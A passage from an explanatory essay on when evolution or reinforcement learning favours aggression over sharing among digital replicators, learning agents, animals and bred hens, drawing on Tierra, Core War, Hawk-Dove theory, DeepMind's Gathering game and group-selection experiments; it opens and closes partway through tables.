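| Programs running and rewriting one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful byte added to the instructions | 94,000 |

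So self-copying programs arise faster by chance than through interaction if the mix of bytes is suitable. They still need to interact with other programs to replace them and take over.

In BFF, a program can reproduce only by overwriting another string, so every program that reproduces destroys others. Tierra's memory protection prevented such overwriting. The takeovers in BFF show that copying spreads once it exists, but not that selection turned harmless programs into destructive ones, because the rules allowed no harmless way to reproduce.

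### Programs bred to disable each other

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, the goal is to destroy the other programs and be the last one running. Two or more programs, called warriors, run in the same memory, where any of them can overwrite any other. A warrior can plant an instruction that stops whichever process tries to execute it.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors, starting from a single one. In each round, the model writes new warriors and modifies existing ones, and the search looks for one that does well in a battle against all the earlier champions, which no longer change. To keep the search from narrowing too early, warriors compete for survival only with others that start a similar number of processes and use a similar amount of memory.

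The scoring rule divides N points among N warriors. It spreads the points evenly over the battle, and the warriors still running at each moment split that moment's points. If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one stops the other halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 points and the loser gets 0.5. This is breeder selection with a reward for disabling rivals. The experiment can show how attack and defence develop under such a reward, but it can't show that aggression would emerge without one.

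Kumar and colleagues first used a single round to evolve a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents. As a group, these specialists defeated or tied with 96.3 per cent of the opponents, but the average specialist did so against only 27.9 per cent.

The researchers then ran the full process 96 times from different starting warriors. To measure general strength, they played each champion one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors and recorded the share it defeated or tied. This share rose over the rounds. One of the best warriors defeated 80 per cent of the human-written programs and tied with another 4 per cent.

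A tie counts as much as a win here, so a warrior can score well by being hard to stop. The most successful warriors tended to run many processes at once, and an opponent has to halt every one of them. So some of the gain was probably in resilience rather than attack.

The warriors' strategies converged weakly. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human-written opponents. Across independent runs, these profiles became more alike over the rounds, while the warriors' code stayed just as varied. The trend shows up only when many runs are pooled, and on the fitted curve full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The same language model rewrote the warriors in every run, so its biases could have pushed them in the same direction. A control without selection would help to interpret the trend.

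The evolved warriors also formed 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) when each new warrior had to face all previous champions instead of only the latest one. A population that adapts only to its current rival can keep repeating such cycles.

### Is exploitation the usual result?

Ray told *Messenger*, a University of Delaware magazine, that his programs "kept coming up with ways to exploit each other", as organisms do in nature. The experiments support the claim that exploitation evolves readily where the rules make it possible and easy, but not that it evolves whenever programs copy themselves without supervision. Ray writes that the operating system and the instruction set determine which relationships between programs can exist. Tierra let programs run each other's code, and they evolved to do so. The self-replicating networks of Schmidgall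 and Hays, by contrast, could place copies only in empty cells, so they could not overwrite their neighbours, and they had no means of running a neighbour's code.

*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares the BFF programs with the much older "symbioorganisms" of Nils Barricelli, a pioneer of digital evolution. In both systems, self-copying structures that nobody designed arose from the local rules of interaction.

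Tierra's method of sharing out processor time also affects how well parasites do. If every turn is equally long, short programs can copy themselves more often, which greatly benefits a parasite that has dropped nearly half its code. Ray could also lengthen a program's turns in proportion to its size. *Ecology* says that he had studied in detail only communities where selection favoured small programs, and that these generally contained many parasites. In long runs that favoured neither small nor large programs, lengths stayed in the eighties for at least 178 million steps and then jumped to between 400 and 800. The best-documented parasites therefore come from conditions that favoured them, and it is unclear how common parasites were under other conditions.

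Programs in Tierra evolved more efficient copying as well as exploitation. After one run of 15 billion steps, Ray examined a program whose copying loop moved three instructions per pass instead of one. Programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling, to reduce overhead. Unrolling gave the program an advantage over its rivals without taking anything from them except the space they were all competing for.

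Polyworld, an early simulation of creatures controlled by neural networks, is another mixed case. The creatures had to find energy and could fight, mate and eat one another. Kumar and colleagues mention that both predation and cooperation developed there. Polyworld's creator, Larry Yaeger, also described a population of "indolent cannibals", which hardly moved, mated with their neighbours and ate the offspring. This strategy worked because the simulation mistakenly let parents produce a child without using any energy, then gain energy by eating it.

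### Do parasites destroy their hosts?

Parasites can wipe out the hosts they need, because a parasite that copies itself faster today will spread even if its descendants run out of hosts. Some argue that this rarely happens, since parasites have fewer chances to reproduce when hosts become scarce, which gives the hosts time to recover. The stable coexistence of Tierra's ancestor and its first parasite fits this argument.

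In Stringmol, programs copy other programs, not themselves. In early experiments, mutation produced parasites, which had lost the copying code but still got copied. They were shorter, so copying them took less time and they multiplied faster. According to Spirov, they quickly drove everything extinct, including themselves. The outcome may have differed from Tierra's because a Tierra host keeps copying itself while a parasite runs its code, whereas a Stringmol program isn't copying anything useful while it copies a parasite.

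In 2021, Hickinbotham and colleagues spread the Stringmol programs out in space so that each interacted only with its neighbours. Many populations still died out early. In the others, hosts and parasites formed moving waves, and the hosts survived long enough to evolve defences, including ways of telling their own kind from parasites. Sometimes the hosts suppressed the parasites so well that the defences became unnecessary and disappeared, and then new parasites evolved.

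Hosts can sometimes survive parasites without spatial structure. Spirov cites a mathematical analysis by Berezovskaya and colleagues in which hosts and parasites could coexist stably even in a well-mixed population, provided that the parasite's reproduction depended entirely on the availability of hosts and not on how much room the environment had left.

Seoane and Solé (2019), in *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life*, built a model in which parasites both improve hosts and endanger them. Each host is a program that predicts a string of ones and zeros. It pays a cost for every guess and earns a reward for every correct one. It copies itself when it has saved enough and dies when its account falls below zero. A parasite lives by predicting its host, and takes its reward from the host's account. On average, one round changes the host's account by

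(p − α)rn − p′r′n′

Here n is the number of bits the host guesses, p is the share it gets right, r is the reward for each correct guess, and α is the cost of a guess divided by that reward. A higher α means a harsher environment. Primed symbols are the same quantities for the parasite.

Suppose a host guesses 10 bits per round, gets 60 per cent right and earns 1 per correct guess. With α at 0.58, it gains 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 per round and survives. Now add a parasite that guesses one of the host's bits, is right 60 per cent of the time and takes 0.35 from the host for each correct guess. The parasite takes 0.21 per round on average, so the host loses a net 0.01 per round and slowly goes bankrupt. At α = 0.55, the same host would gain 0.5 per round before the parasite took its share, and could survive.

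In the simulations, even the simplest parasites raised the average complexity of the surviving hosts, because simple hosts were easier to predict and lost more. But with parasites present, the whole population also collapsed in milder environments than it did without them. The parasites could neither die nor reproduce, so their demands did not ease as the hosts weakened.

When Seoane and Solé allowed the parasites to die, reproduce and mutate, hosts and parasites became more and more complex under some settings, with long pauses and occasional collapses in complexity, while the hosts still filled all the available space. This depended on parasites that left their hosts enough to live on and needed far fewer resources than the hosts to maintain and copy themselves.

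## When does selection favour fighting over sharing?

In BFF, programs could reproduce only by overwriting others, so selection could not favour a peaceful alternative. In most contests over resources, however, competitors can either fight or share. Biologists worked out how selection acts on that choice in the 1970s, when they were trying to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death.

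Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, describe male snakes that wrestle without using their fangs and mule deer that don't attack an opponent that has turned away. The usual explanation for this restraint was that unlimited fighting would endanger the species, but that would require selection between groups as well as between individuals. Maynard Smith and Price asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal.

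### Hawks and doves

The best-known model from this work is the Hawk-Dove game. Two individuals meet over a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove shares the prize with another dove and retreats from a hawk. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that costs C, so each averages (V − C)/2. Payoffs are added to a baseline number of offspring, which is why they can be negative. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, they are:

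| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

The replicator equation turns these payoffs into a rate of change:

dx/dt = x(f_H − φ)

Here x is the share of hawks, f_H is a hawk's average payoff, and φ is the average payoff in the whole population. In other words, as *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) explains, the growth rate per hawk is proportional to how far hawks do better than average. If individuals meet at random, a hawk's opponent is another hawk with probability x, so f_H = x(V − C)/2 + (1 − x)V, and a dove's average payoff is f_D = (1 − x)V/2. Since φ = x f_H + (1 − x)f_D, the equation becomes

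dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_H − f_D) = x(1 − x)(V − Cx)/2

The factor x(1 − x) is the variance of the trait and f_H − f_D is the slope, so this is the selection term of Price's equation in continuous time. The model assumes no copying bias.

When 10 per cent of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 3.3 and a dove 1.8, so hawks spread. When 70 per cent are hawks, they fight one another so often that they average −0.9, while doves average 0.6, and the share of hawks falls. The payoffs are equal when the share of hawks, x, is V/C, which is 40 per cent here, and everyone then averages 1.2. Everyone would average 2 if they all shared. But a population of doves can't last once a hawk appears, because a hawk among doves gets 4.

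Maynard Smith and Price call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once most of the population uses it, no rare alternative would do better. Let E(I, J) be the payoff to strategy I against strategy J. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if one of these conditions holds for every alternative J:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I)
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

The second condition covers alternatives that do equally well against the common strategy. Such an alternative could spread by chance until individuals using it start to meet each other, so its payoff against itself matters too.

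With an injury cost of 10, neither pure strategy is stable. A dove among hawks gets 0, while hawks get −3 against each other, and a hawk among doves gets 4, while doves get 2 against each other. Fighting at random in 40 per cent of contests is stable. Every strategy, including this mixed one, gets 1.2 against it, so its stability depends on the second condition, that it does better against each alternative than the alternative does against itself. It gets −1.2 against hawks, who get −3 against each other, and 2.8 against doves, who get 2 against each other. The same level of fighting can come from a population in which 40 per cent of individuals always fight or one in which everyone fights 40 per cent of the time.

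If the injury cost falls to 4, a hawk averages 0 against another hawk, the same as a dove gets against a hawk. The first condition is therefore a tie, and the second favours hawks because they do better against doves than doves do. Hawk is now evolutionarily stable, and hawks take over any population that contains some.

| Injury cost (prize = 4) | Hawks | Meetings that become fights | Average payoff |
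|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Making injuries less severe can leave everyone worse off, because the additional fights do more harm than the milder injuries prevent. Reducing severity further helps only after hawks have taken over. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) also notes that the level of aggression depends on the ratio of the prize to the harm from injury, so doubling both does not change the share of hawks. Whether selection favours attacks by an AI system competing with others therefore depends on what the attacker could lose as well as what it could gain.

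### Opponents that fight back

The 1973 paper reported a computer simulation with five strategies. None was called Dove, and some could retaliate. In each contest, two animals took turns choosing a harmless tactic, a dangerous one, or retreat. A win scored 60 and a serious injury scored −100, with small adjustments for scratches and time. Each dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent.

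Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. "Mouse" never used dangerous tactics and fled if its opponent did. "Hawk" always used dangerous tactics. "Bully" attacked but backed down if the opponent kept fighting. "Retaliator" attacked only in response to an attack. "Prober-Retaliator" also retaliated, but sometimes attacked unprovoked and continued if the opponent did not hit back. The table gives the average payoff to each strategy in three kinds of population.

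| Strategy | Among Mice | Among Hawks | Among Retaliators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Bully | 80.0 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | −20.1 | 26.9 |

A Hawk does very well among Mice but badly among Retaliators. Maynard Smith and Price describe Retaliator as evolutionarily stable because no other strategy does better against it. It does not strictly meet their definition, since Mice and Retaliators never fight each other and do equally well in any mixture. Mice can therefore become more common by chance. Once they make up more than 7 per cent of the population, unprovoked attacks become advantageous, and Prober-Retaliators replace Retaliators as the main type. Hosts in Stringmol lost their defences in a similar way after they had suppressed the parasites.

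Two changes to the simulation made Hawk stable. One raised the chance that a dangerous move caused serious injury from 10 to 90 per cent, which gave an advantage to whoever struck first. The other made the penalty for retreating as large as the penalty for being injured. Maynard Smith and Price compare this to a species in which an animal fights only once and its reproduction depends entirely on the result. An evolutionary algorithm that deletes the loser of every contest, whether it fought or withdrew, creates much the same conditions.

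### Meeting the same opponent again

Retaliation can also work across contests when the same individuals keep meeting. Researchers usually study this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. (Hawk-Dove becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when the loss from an injury is smaller than the value of the prize.) In a simple version, each player can give up c points to give the other b points. If b is 3 and c is 1, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get nothing, and a defector gets 3 from a cooperator, who loses 1. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does.

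Suppose one player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. An opponent that always defects gets b once and nothing afterwards. An opponent that always cooperates gets b − c per round for an average of 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Cooperating yields more on average if (b − c)/(1 − δ) > b, which simplifies to δ > c/b. In the example, the chance of another round must exceed one third.

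*Coopshift* (2026) cites experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette in which experienced human players cooperated more when further rounds were more likely. Language models have been less predictable. In tournaments reported in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini model always defected when each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last, but OpenAI's model always cooperated. *Coopshift* compared telling models that the game was ending with telling them that it would almost certainly continue and that they should maximise their long-run points. The second instruction could raise or lower cooperation, depending on the game and the model. These tests measure how models behave before any selection, so they don't show which behaviour selection would favour.

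Repeated play also allows a subtler form of exploitation. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered "extortionate" strategies, which keep a player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple of the opponent's. In the example above, a player can secure three times the opponent's gain by cooperating 60 per cent of the time after the opponent cooperates and never after a defection. An opponent that always cooperates then gets 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 per round, and the extortioner gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. The opponent still has no better reply, because constant defection would earn it nothing.

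In the simulations in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012), which allowed any strategy with a memory of one round, selection favoured extortion only in very small populations, of about ten or fewer. There, doing better than a particular rival can matter more than doing well in absolute terms. As extortioners become common, they meet each other more often. Each strategy then fixes its user's gain at three times the other's, which is possible only if both gain nothing. Two players who use "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round, get the full 2 points each.

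Extortioners could help cooperation spread, because they could displace constant defectors by chance and cooperative strategies could then displace them. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) reports that evolving populations spend disproportionately long near generous strategies, in which a player accepts the larger share of the loss when the pair falls short of full cooperation.

Extortion can last in large populations if the players come from two separate groups, such as hosts and their symbionts, because extortioners in the same group then never play each other. The group that evolves more slowly benefits. In one simulation by Hilbe and colleagues, symbionts adapted faster and gained at first, but the hosts evolved extortion and eventually took more than 90 per cent of the surplus.

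### Gathering and Wolfpack

In these models, an individual simply fights or shares, but real agents also have to learn how to do either. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied this learning in 2017 with two simple video games.

The first game in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) is called Gathering. Two agents move around a grid and get one point for each apple they collect. Each apple grows back after a set time. The agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to get more apples. Each agent had its own small neural network, which learned by reinforcement over 40 million steps.

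Agents became more aggressive when apples grew back slowly. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, removing the rival brought no benefit, and agents did not learn to attack. They also fired more when a hit removed the rival for longer. Leibo and colleagues call this removal time "conflict-cost", but raising it has the opposite effect to raising C in the Hawk-Dove game. The victim loses that time, while the attacker gets longer alone with the apples. An agent that never fires gets no time alone with them and risks being removed itself, so fear as well as greed can favour attack.

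In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was larger and when the rewarded area was wider. Some pairs met before hunting. In others, the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner.

Leibo and colleagues also found that larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. They suggest that larger networks can learn harder behaviour. Hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

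Some press reports mentioned only the first of these results. OODA Loop's *Google's new AI has learned to become "highly aggressive" in stressful situations* (2017) quotes a ScienceAlert article saying that "sabotage, greed, and aggression set in" once the researchers tested more complex agents. SiliconANGLE (2017) also reported the Wolfpack result. DeepMind's own summary, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017) by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, stated that greater capacity could bring more or less cooperation, depending on the situation. The default networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units each, so even the Gathering result is weak evidence about whether a more capable modern system would be more aggressive.

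In a less publicised result, agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive in Gathering and hunted alone more often in Wolfpack. Patience favours attacking in Gathering because an agent spends time aiming now and collects the extra apples later. This seems to conflict with the theory of repeated games, in which a longer future supports cooperation. But these agents chose their actions from their current view alone, with no memory of earlier events, so they could not cooperate or retaliate based on a rival's past conduct. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) warns that cooperation rates in repeated dilemmas reflect a combination of the learning algorithm, the agents' memory and the weight they give to the future.

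### Would bred agents behave the same way?

The agents in Gathering learned through reinforcement, which favours rewarded actions much as selection favours successful types. Scarce apples and low risks for the attacker should therefore favour aggression among evolved agents too. How hard it is to attack should also matter, because mutation would first have to produce an agent that can aim.

The comparison between learning and breeding is less reliable for rivals. In Gathering, an agent's reward depended on its own apples, not on the other agent's score. Suppose a breeder instead copied whichever of two agents had collected more apples. Disabling its rival would then help an agent even if the agent gained no extra apples, so breeding could produce more aggression than learning did. This advantage shrinks in a large population, because hurting one competitor barely changes an agent's rank.

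Learners can also settle into fixed roles. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) describes two agents that started in symmetrical positions, but one learned to act like a hawk and the other like a dove. Similarly, under the replicator equation, two separate populations that play only against each other end up with one all hawks and the other all doves. A single population whose members meet at random and cannot tell their roles apart instead reaches the mixture described earlier.

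### What later simulations changed

In the Gathering game, attackers had an easy target and lost only the time they spent firing. Fighting was riskier for the simulated creatures in *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025), which earned rewards by fetching bricks. When two creatures fought, the stronger one won. In early trials, the winner got no direct reward, but the loser dropped any brick it was carrying and could not act for 5, 20 or 50 seconds. Fights were fairly rare because most creatures did better by fetching bricks than by risking a defeat. They became common only after the researcher added a reward for winning. We would expect this from the Hawk-Dove game when an attacker can easily lose.

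*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) varied how much damage an attack did, with four runs for each setting. At full strength, one attack killed its victim. Halving the damage considerably reduced attacks per agent and deaths per attack. The populations grew larger, and the agents spent more time moving and eating. Halving the damage again made much less difference.

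This result is consistent with the Hawk-Dove game, even though milder injuries lead to more fighting in that game. C is the harm that an attacker risks, and an attacker that kills with one blow has little to fear from its victim. A weaker attack gives the victim a chance to escape or hit back. The result is closer to the 1973 simulation, in which Hawk became stable when a single blow usually caused serious injury. Dangerous weapons may therefore deter fighting if both sides can use them, but they encourage it if the first strike settles the contest.

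Later work on scarcity gives a less clear picture. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version of Gathering in which language models write the agents' strategies. It notes that attacks waste time and reduce the total harvest, so under scarcity an attack can benefit one agent while leaving less for the group. Scarcity also affects some competitors more than others. When *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of jobs available to language-model agents, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but the three small ones remained active throughout.

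How aggressive agents appear also depends on how long an experiment runs. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes a typical course of learning in a related game, where overharvesting reduces later supplies. Agents first explore and harvest inefficiently, then deplete the resource and fight, and finally learn to harvest more sustainably. A study that stopped during the second phase would overestimate how aggressive the agents eventually become. In Gathering, by contrast, when the agents' use of the beam changed during training, it almost always increased.

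## Does selecting groups instead of individuals reduce aggression?

The agents in Gathering lost little by knocking out a rival, because their reward counted only their own apples. Poultry breeders have a similar problem. Hens that share a cage sometimes peck one another to death, and a breeder who ranks them by individual egg records may choose a hen that lays well but injures her neighbours. In 1982, William Muir of Purdue University began an experiment in which he ranked whole cages instead.

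In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) caged hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent, and eggs per hen, counting hens that died, rose from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days in the year, while living hens laid only about 30 per cent faster.

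Muir selected hens by counting eggs. "We don't even look at (the hen's) behaviour," he told The Western Producer, a farming newspaper. This still favoured gentleness, because hens that left one another alone laid more eggs.

The experiment shows that selection for output can produce a peaceful population, but it is weaker evidence that selecting individual hens makes them violent. Muir kept the unselected comparison hens in separate cages, where they could not peck each other. Their mortality of 9.1 per cent therefore shows how many hens die without any fighting, but not what individual selection would have done in a shared cage. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes the hen work as a direct comparison with individually selected birds from the same stock, whose survival got worse, but the 1996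 summary does not mention an individually selected line.

*Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard* (Durham, 2009) reports mortality of 20 per cent in a group-selected line, 54 per cent in a control line and 89 per cent in a commercial line, all housed in communal cages. The difference between the group-selected and control lines is good evidence that selecting whole cages of hens reduced the killing. The higher mortality in the commercial line suggests that breeding for individual output increased it, although that line may have differed from the control in other ways.

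### Why the unit of selection matters

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, review a model that separates two things an animal's genes do. They have a direct effect, D, on the animal's own result and a social effect, S, on the result of each cage-mate. In a cage of n animals, one animal's genes therefore change the cage's total by

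D + (n − 1)S

Suppose that an aggressive hen in a cage of nine lays 10 more eggs than she otherwise would, but makes each of her eight neighbours lay 3 fewer. The cage's total falls by 14. A breeder who compares individual hens is therefore more likely to select her, while one who compares whole cages is less likely to. If the first breeder continues until every hen is equally aggressive, each hen gains 10 eggs from her own aggression but loses 24 to her neighbours', so she lays 14 fewer even though the breeder was selecting for more eggs.

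When cage-mates are unrelated, individual selection raises the population's average only if

Var(D) + (n − 1)Cov(D, S) > 0

The left-hand side is the covariance between an animal's own result and its genes' effect on the whole cage. If S is always −0.3 times D, as in the example, the covariance is 1 − 8 × 0.3 = −1.4 for each unit of variance in D, so the average falls. Selecting whole cages cannot lower the average in this way because the cage's score already includes the harm to cagemates.

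Ellen and colleagues used genetic estimates from real hens to predict how much one generation of selection would change average survival. The table gives the predictions in days, assuming equally strict selection in every case.

| Hens | What the breeder selects | Unrelated cage-mates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbred | Individuals | −8.1 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Crossbred | Whole cages | 10.5 | 17.5 | 24.1 |
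| Purebred | Individuals | 9.7 | 12.6 | 15.5 |
| Purebred | Whole cages | 9.6 | 16.1 | 22.1 |

Selection for individual success increases aggression only when aggression benefits the aggressor. In the crossbred hens, genes that helped a hen survive tended to shorten her neighbours' lives, so selecting the longest-lived individuals would reduce survival. The purebred hens had no such conflict, and individual selection among unrelated birds should work as well as selecting whole cages. Mink that bite more also get bitten more, so being aggressive doesn't protect a mink from injury.

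An experiment with Japanese quail tested this more directly. Muir bred two lines for body weight from the same stock, in cages of 16 birds with limited access to food. For the first line, he chose parents by their estimated effect on their own weight. For the second, he also counted their estimated effect on their cage-mates' weight. After six generations, the second line was significantly heavier and its mortality had fallen slightly. The first line did not gain weight, and its mortality rose by 0.32 deaths per hatch (±0.15), according to *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*.

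In the quail, selection for individual output produced a more dangerous population without increasing output. Muir remedied this while still selecting individual birds rather than groups, by including in each bird's score the harm it did to others. This method requires good estimates of that harm, whereas a cage's total output reflects it automatically.

Selecting whole families quickly increases inbreeding and uses up the variation that further selection needs. Results can also be inconsistent outside the laboratory. In a project at a commercial breeding company, Ellen and colleagues selected hens by the survival of relatives in family cages. Hens from the selected line lived 13 days longer than the control hens in one generation and 19 days longer in another, but 12 days less in a third. They note that cannibalism is very sensitive to crowding, light and climate.

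### Relatives and Hamilton's rule

In the table, individual selection works better when cage-mates are sisters. An aggressive hen's sisters are likely to be aggressive too, so their aggression harms her even though her own helps her.

Muir and colleagues tested the effect of housing relatives together in a second quail experiment. They used the same statistical method to choose parents for two lines, but kept one line in cages of half-siblings and the other in cages where every bird had a different father. Weight rose ten times as fast in the family cages, and mortality was 6.6 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent in the mixed cages. The method used relatives' records, so when relatives shared a cage it also took into account how well the cage did. Some of the difference in mortality may have arisen because all the chicks spent their first two weeks with their own family, and only those in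 the mixed cages were then housed with strangers.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton had published a general rule for such cases in 1964. A trait that makes an individual help others at its own expense spreads if

rb > c

Here c is what the helper loses in offspring, b is what the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more alike two individuals are than two random members of the population. It is 0 for a random partner, 0.5 for a full sibling and 1 for an exact copy.

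If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, helping a full sibling gives 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so the trait spreads. Helping a half-sibling, with a relatedness of 0.25, gives 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25, so the trait declines. The threshold for relatedness is c/b, or one third. Tit-for-tat had the same threshold in the repeated game with these payoffs, but for the chance of another round.

Hamilton's rule also applies to refraining from harm. In the example with nine hens, a hen that stops attacking gives up 10 eggs and saves her neighbours 24. Restraint therefore spreads under individual selection if the hens' relatedness to their neighbours exceeds 10/24, or about 0.42, which is true of full sisters (0.5) but not half-sisters (0.25).

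*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule with simulated robots. There were 200 groups of eight robots, and each robot earned points by pushing food items to a white wall. A small neural network steered each robot and decided whether it kept the reward for an item or split it among the other seven in its group. A robot's chance of reproducing was proportional to the points it kept plus those it received.

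Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by cloning robots. A group of eight copies of one robot has a relatedness of 1. A group with three copies of one robot, three of another and two of a third has a relatedness of about 0.25, because on average a quarter of a robot's groupmates are its clones. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran each of the 25 treatments 20 times for 500 generations.

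Sharing became common whenever relatedness was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, the average level of sharing did not differ significantly from its starting value of 50 per cent, but the level varied widely between populations. Chance should produce this pattern when sharing brings no net advantage or disadvantage, so these runs were much like a neutral control.

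The robots could not recognise their clones or remember past encounters, so grouping alone directed the benefits of sharing towards clones. Theorists had warned that the rule might fail when mutations often have large effects and genes interact. Both conditions were present in this experiment, which strengthens the result. The test was easy in another respect, because the researchers fixed the value of a shared item regardless of what the other robots did. The robots also could not attack each other, so the experiment measured generosity and not aggression.

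*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar contrast in pairs of robots. When robots foraged with their own clones, they evolved to help often. In all ten simulations with random partners, they evolved to avoid helping and helped less than they would have by accident.

### Rewarding a team

A designer of learning agents can also choose whether to reward each agent for its own result or for the team's. An agent rewarded for the team's total lowers its own reward when it damages a teammate, just as a hen that injured a cagemate lowered the result for the whole cage.

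*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an experiment that combined both kinds of reward. Ten robots shared an arena with small tokens, which one robot could push, and large ones, which needed at least two. Moving a small token to the wall earned a point for the robot that pushed it, while moving a large one there earned a point for every robot in the group. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots worked together to push the large ones. When the arena contained only large tokens, robots evolved to cooperate in pushing them.

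A partial team reward was not enough for unrelated robots because selection still acted on individual scores. Two robots that deliver a large token together earn 10 points for the group, compared with 2 if each delivers a small one. But each of the two gets one point either way, and a small token doesn't require a partner. The other eight robots also get a point each from the large token without doing anything.

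Full team rewards have a different weakness, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. A team's total says little about what any one member contributed. The breeding model shows how much this matters for selection. The covariance between a group's average result and one member's total effect is a fraction of what it would be in a group of clones:

(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

In a group of nine, this fraction is 1/9 for unrelated members, 1/3 for half-siblings and 1 for clones. A selfish member of a mixed group can therefore benefit from its teammates' work and be copied along with them. A group of clones contains only one type, so the group's result is a good measure of that type, and a breeder can select whole teams without this loss of accuracy.

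Team rewards also only discourage harm to the team. The shared reward in Wolfpack encouraged the wolves to cooperate, but in catching prey.

### Kindness inside the group and hostility outside it

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulated 20 groups of 26 people that could attack each other, with parameters meant to resemble the lives of early human foragers. Each person inherited two traits, which determined whether they were altruistic and whether they were parochial or tolerant. Altruists gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 shared by the whole group. Parochial people were hostile to other groups, while tolerant people gained from peaceful contact with them. Only people who were both altruistic and parochial fought in wars.

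Each trait was a disadvantage within the group. An altruist gave up 0.01 and got back less than 0.001 as a share of the benefit, and a parochial person missed the gains from peaceful contact with other groups. War counteracted this disadvantage because groups with more fighters tended to win, and the winners killed some of the losers and replaced them with their own offspring. Fighters would still have done better by not fighting, even after counting their group's better chance of winning. But the benefits of victory went disproportionately to other fighters because the winning groups contained more of them.

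The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the first, most people were tolerant and selfish, and 24 per cent of contacts between groups were hostile. In the second, two thirds of people were parochial altruists, three quarters of contacts were hostile, and war killed 3.6 per cent of the population per generation. The population rarely switched between the states, but a switch could take fewer than 200 generations.

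In the second state, parochial altruists are kinder to their own group, but people end up poorer. If everybody were a parochial altruist, each person would net 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 per generation from sharing, compared with 0.026 from contact with a neighbouring group of 26 if everybody were tolerant and selfish. Selection between groups can therefore sustain an outcome that is worse for the whole population, as selection between individuals did in the Hawk-Dove game.

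Choi and Bowles do not claim that genes for these traits exist, and the model does not show that altruism always leads to war. Larger groups and more migration made both parochial altruism and war deaths less common, because they made the groups more alike. Evenly matched groups rarely fought, and selection between groups had fewer differences to act on.

Groups can also discriminate without fighting. Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated agents on a grid that carried one of four visible tags, comparable to colours. Each agent inherited its tag and two rules, one for whether to help neighbours with the same tag and one for neighbours with a different tag. After 2,000 rounds, the population had roughly this composition:

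| Type | Helps its own tag | Helps other tags | Share of agents |
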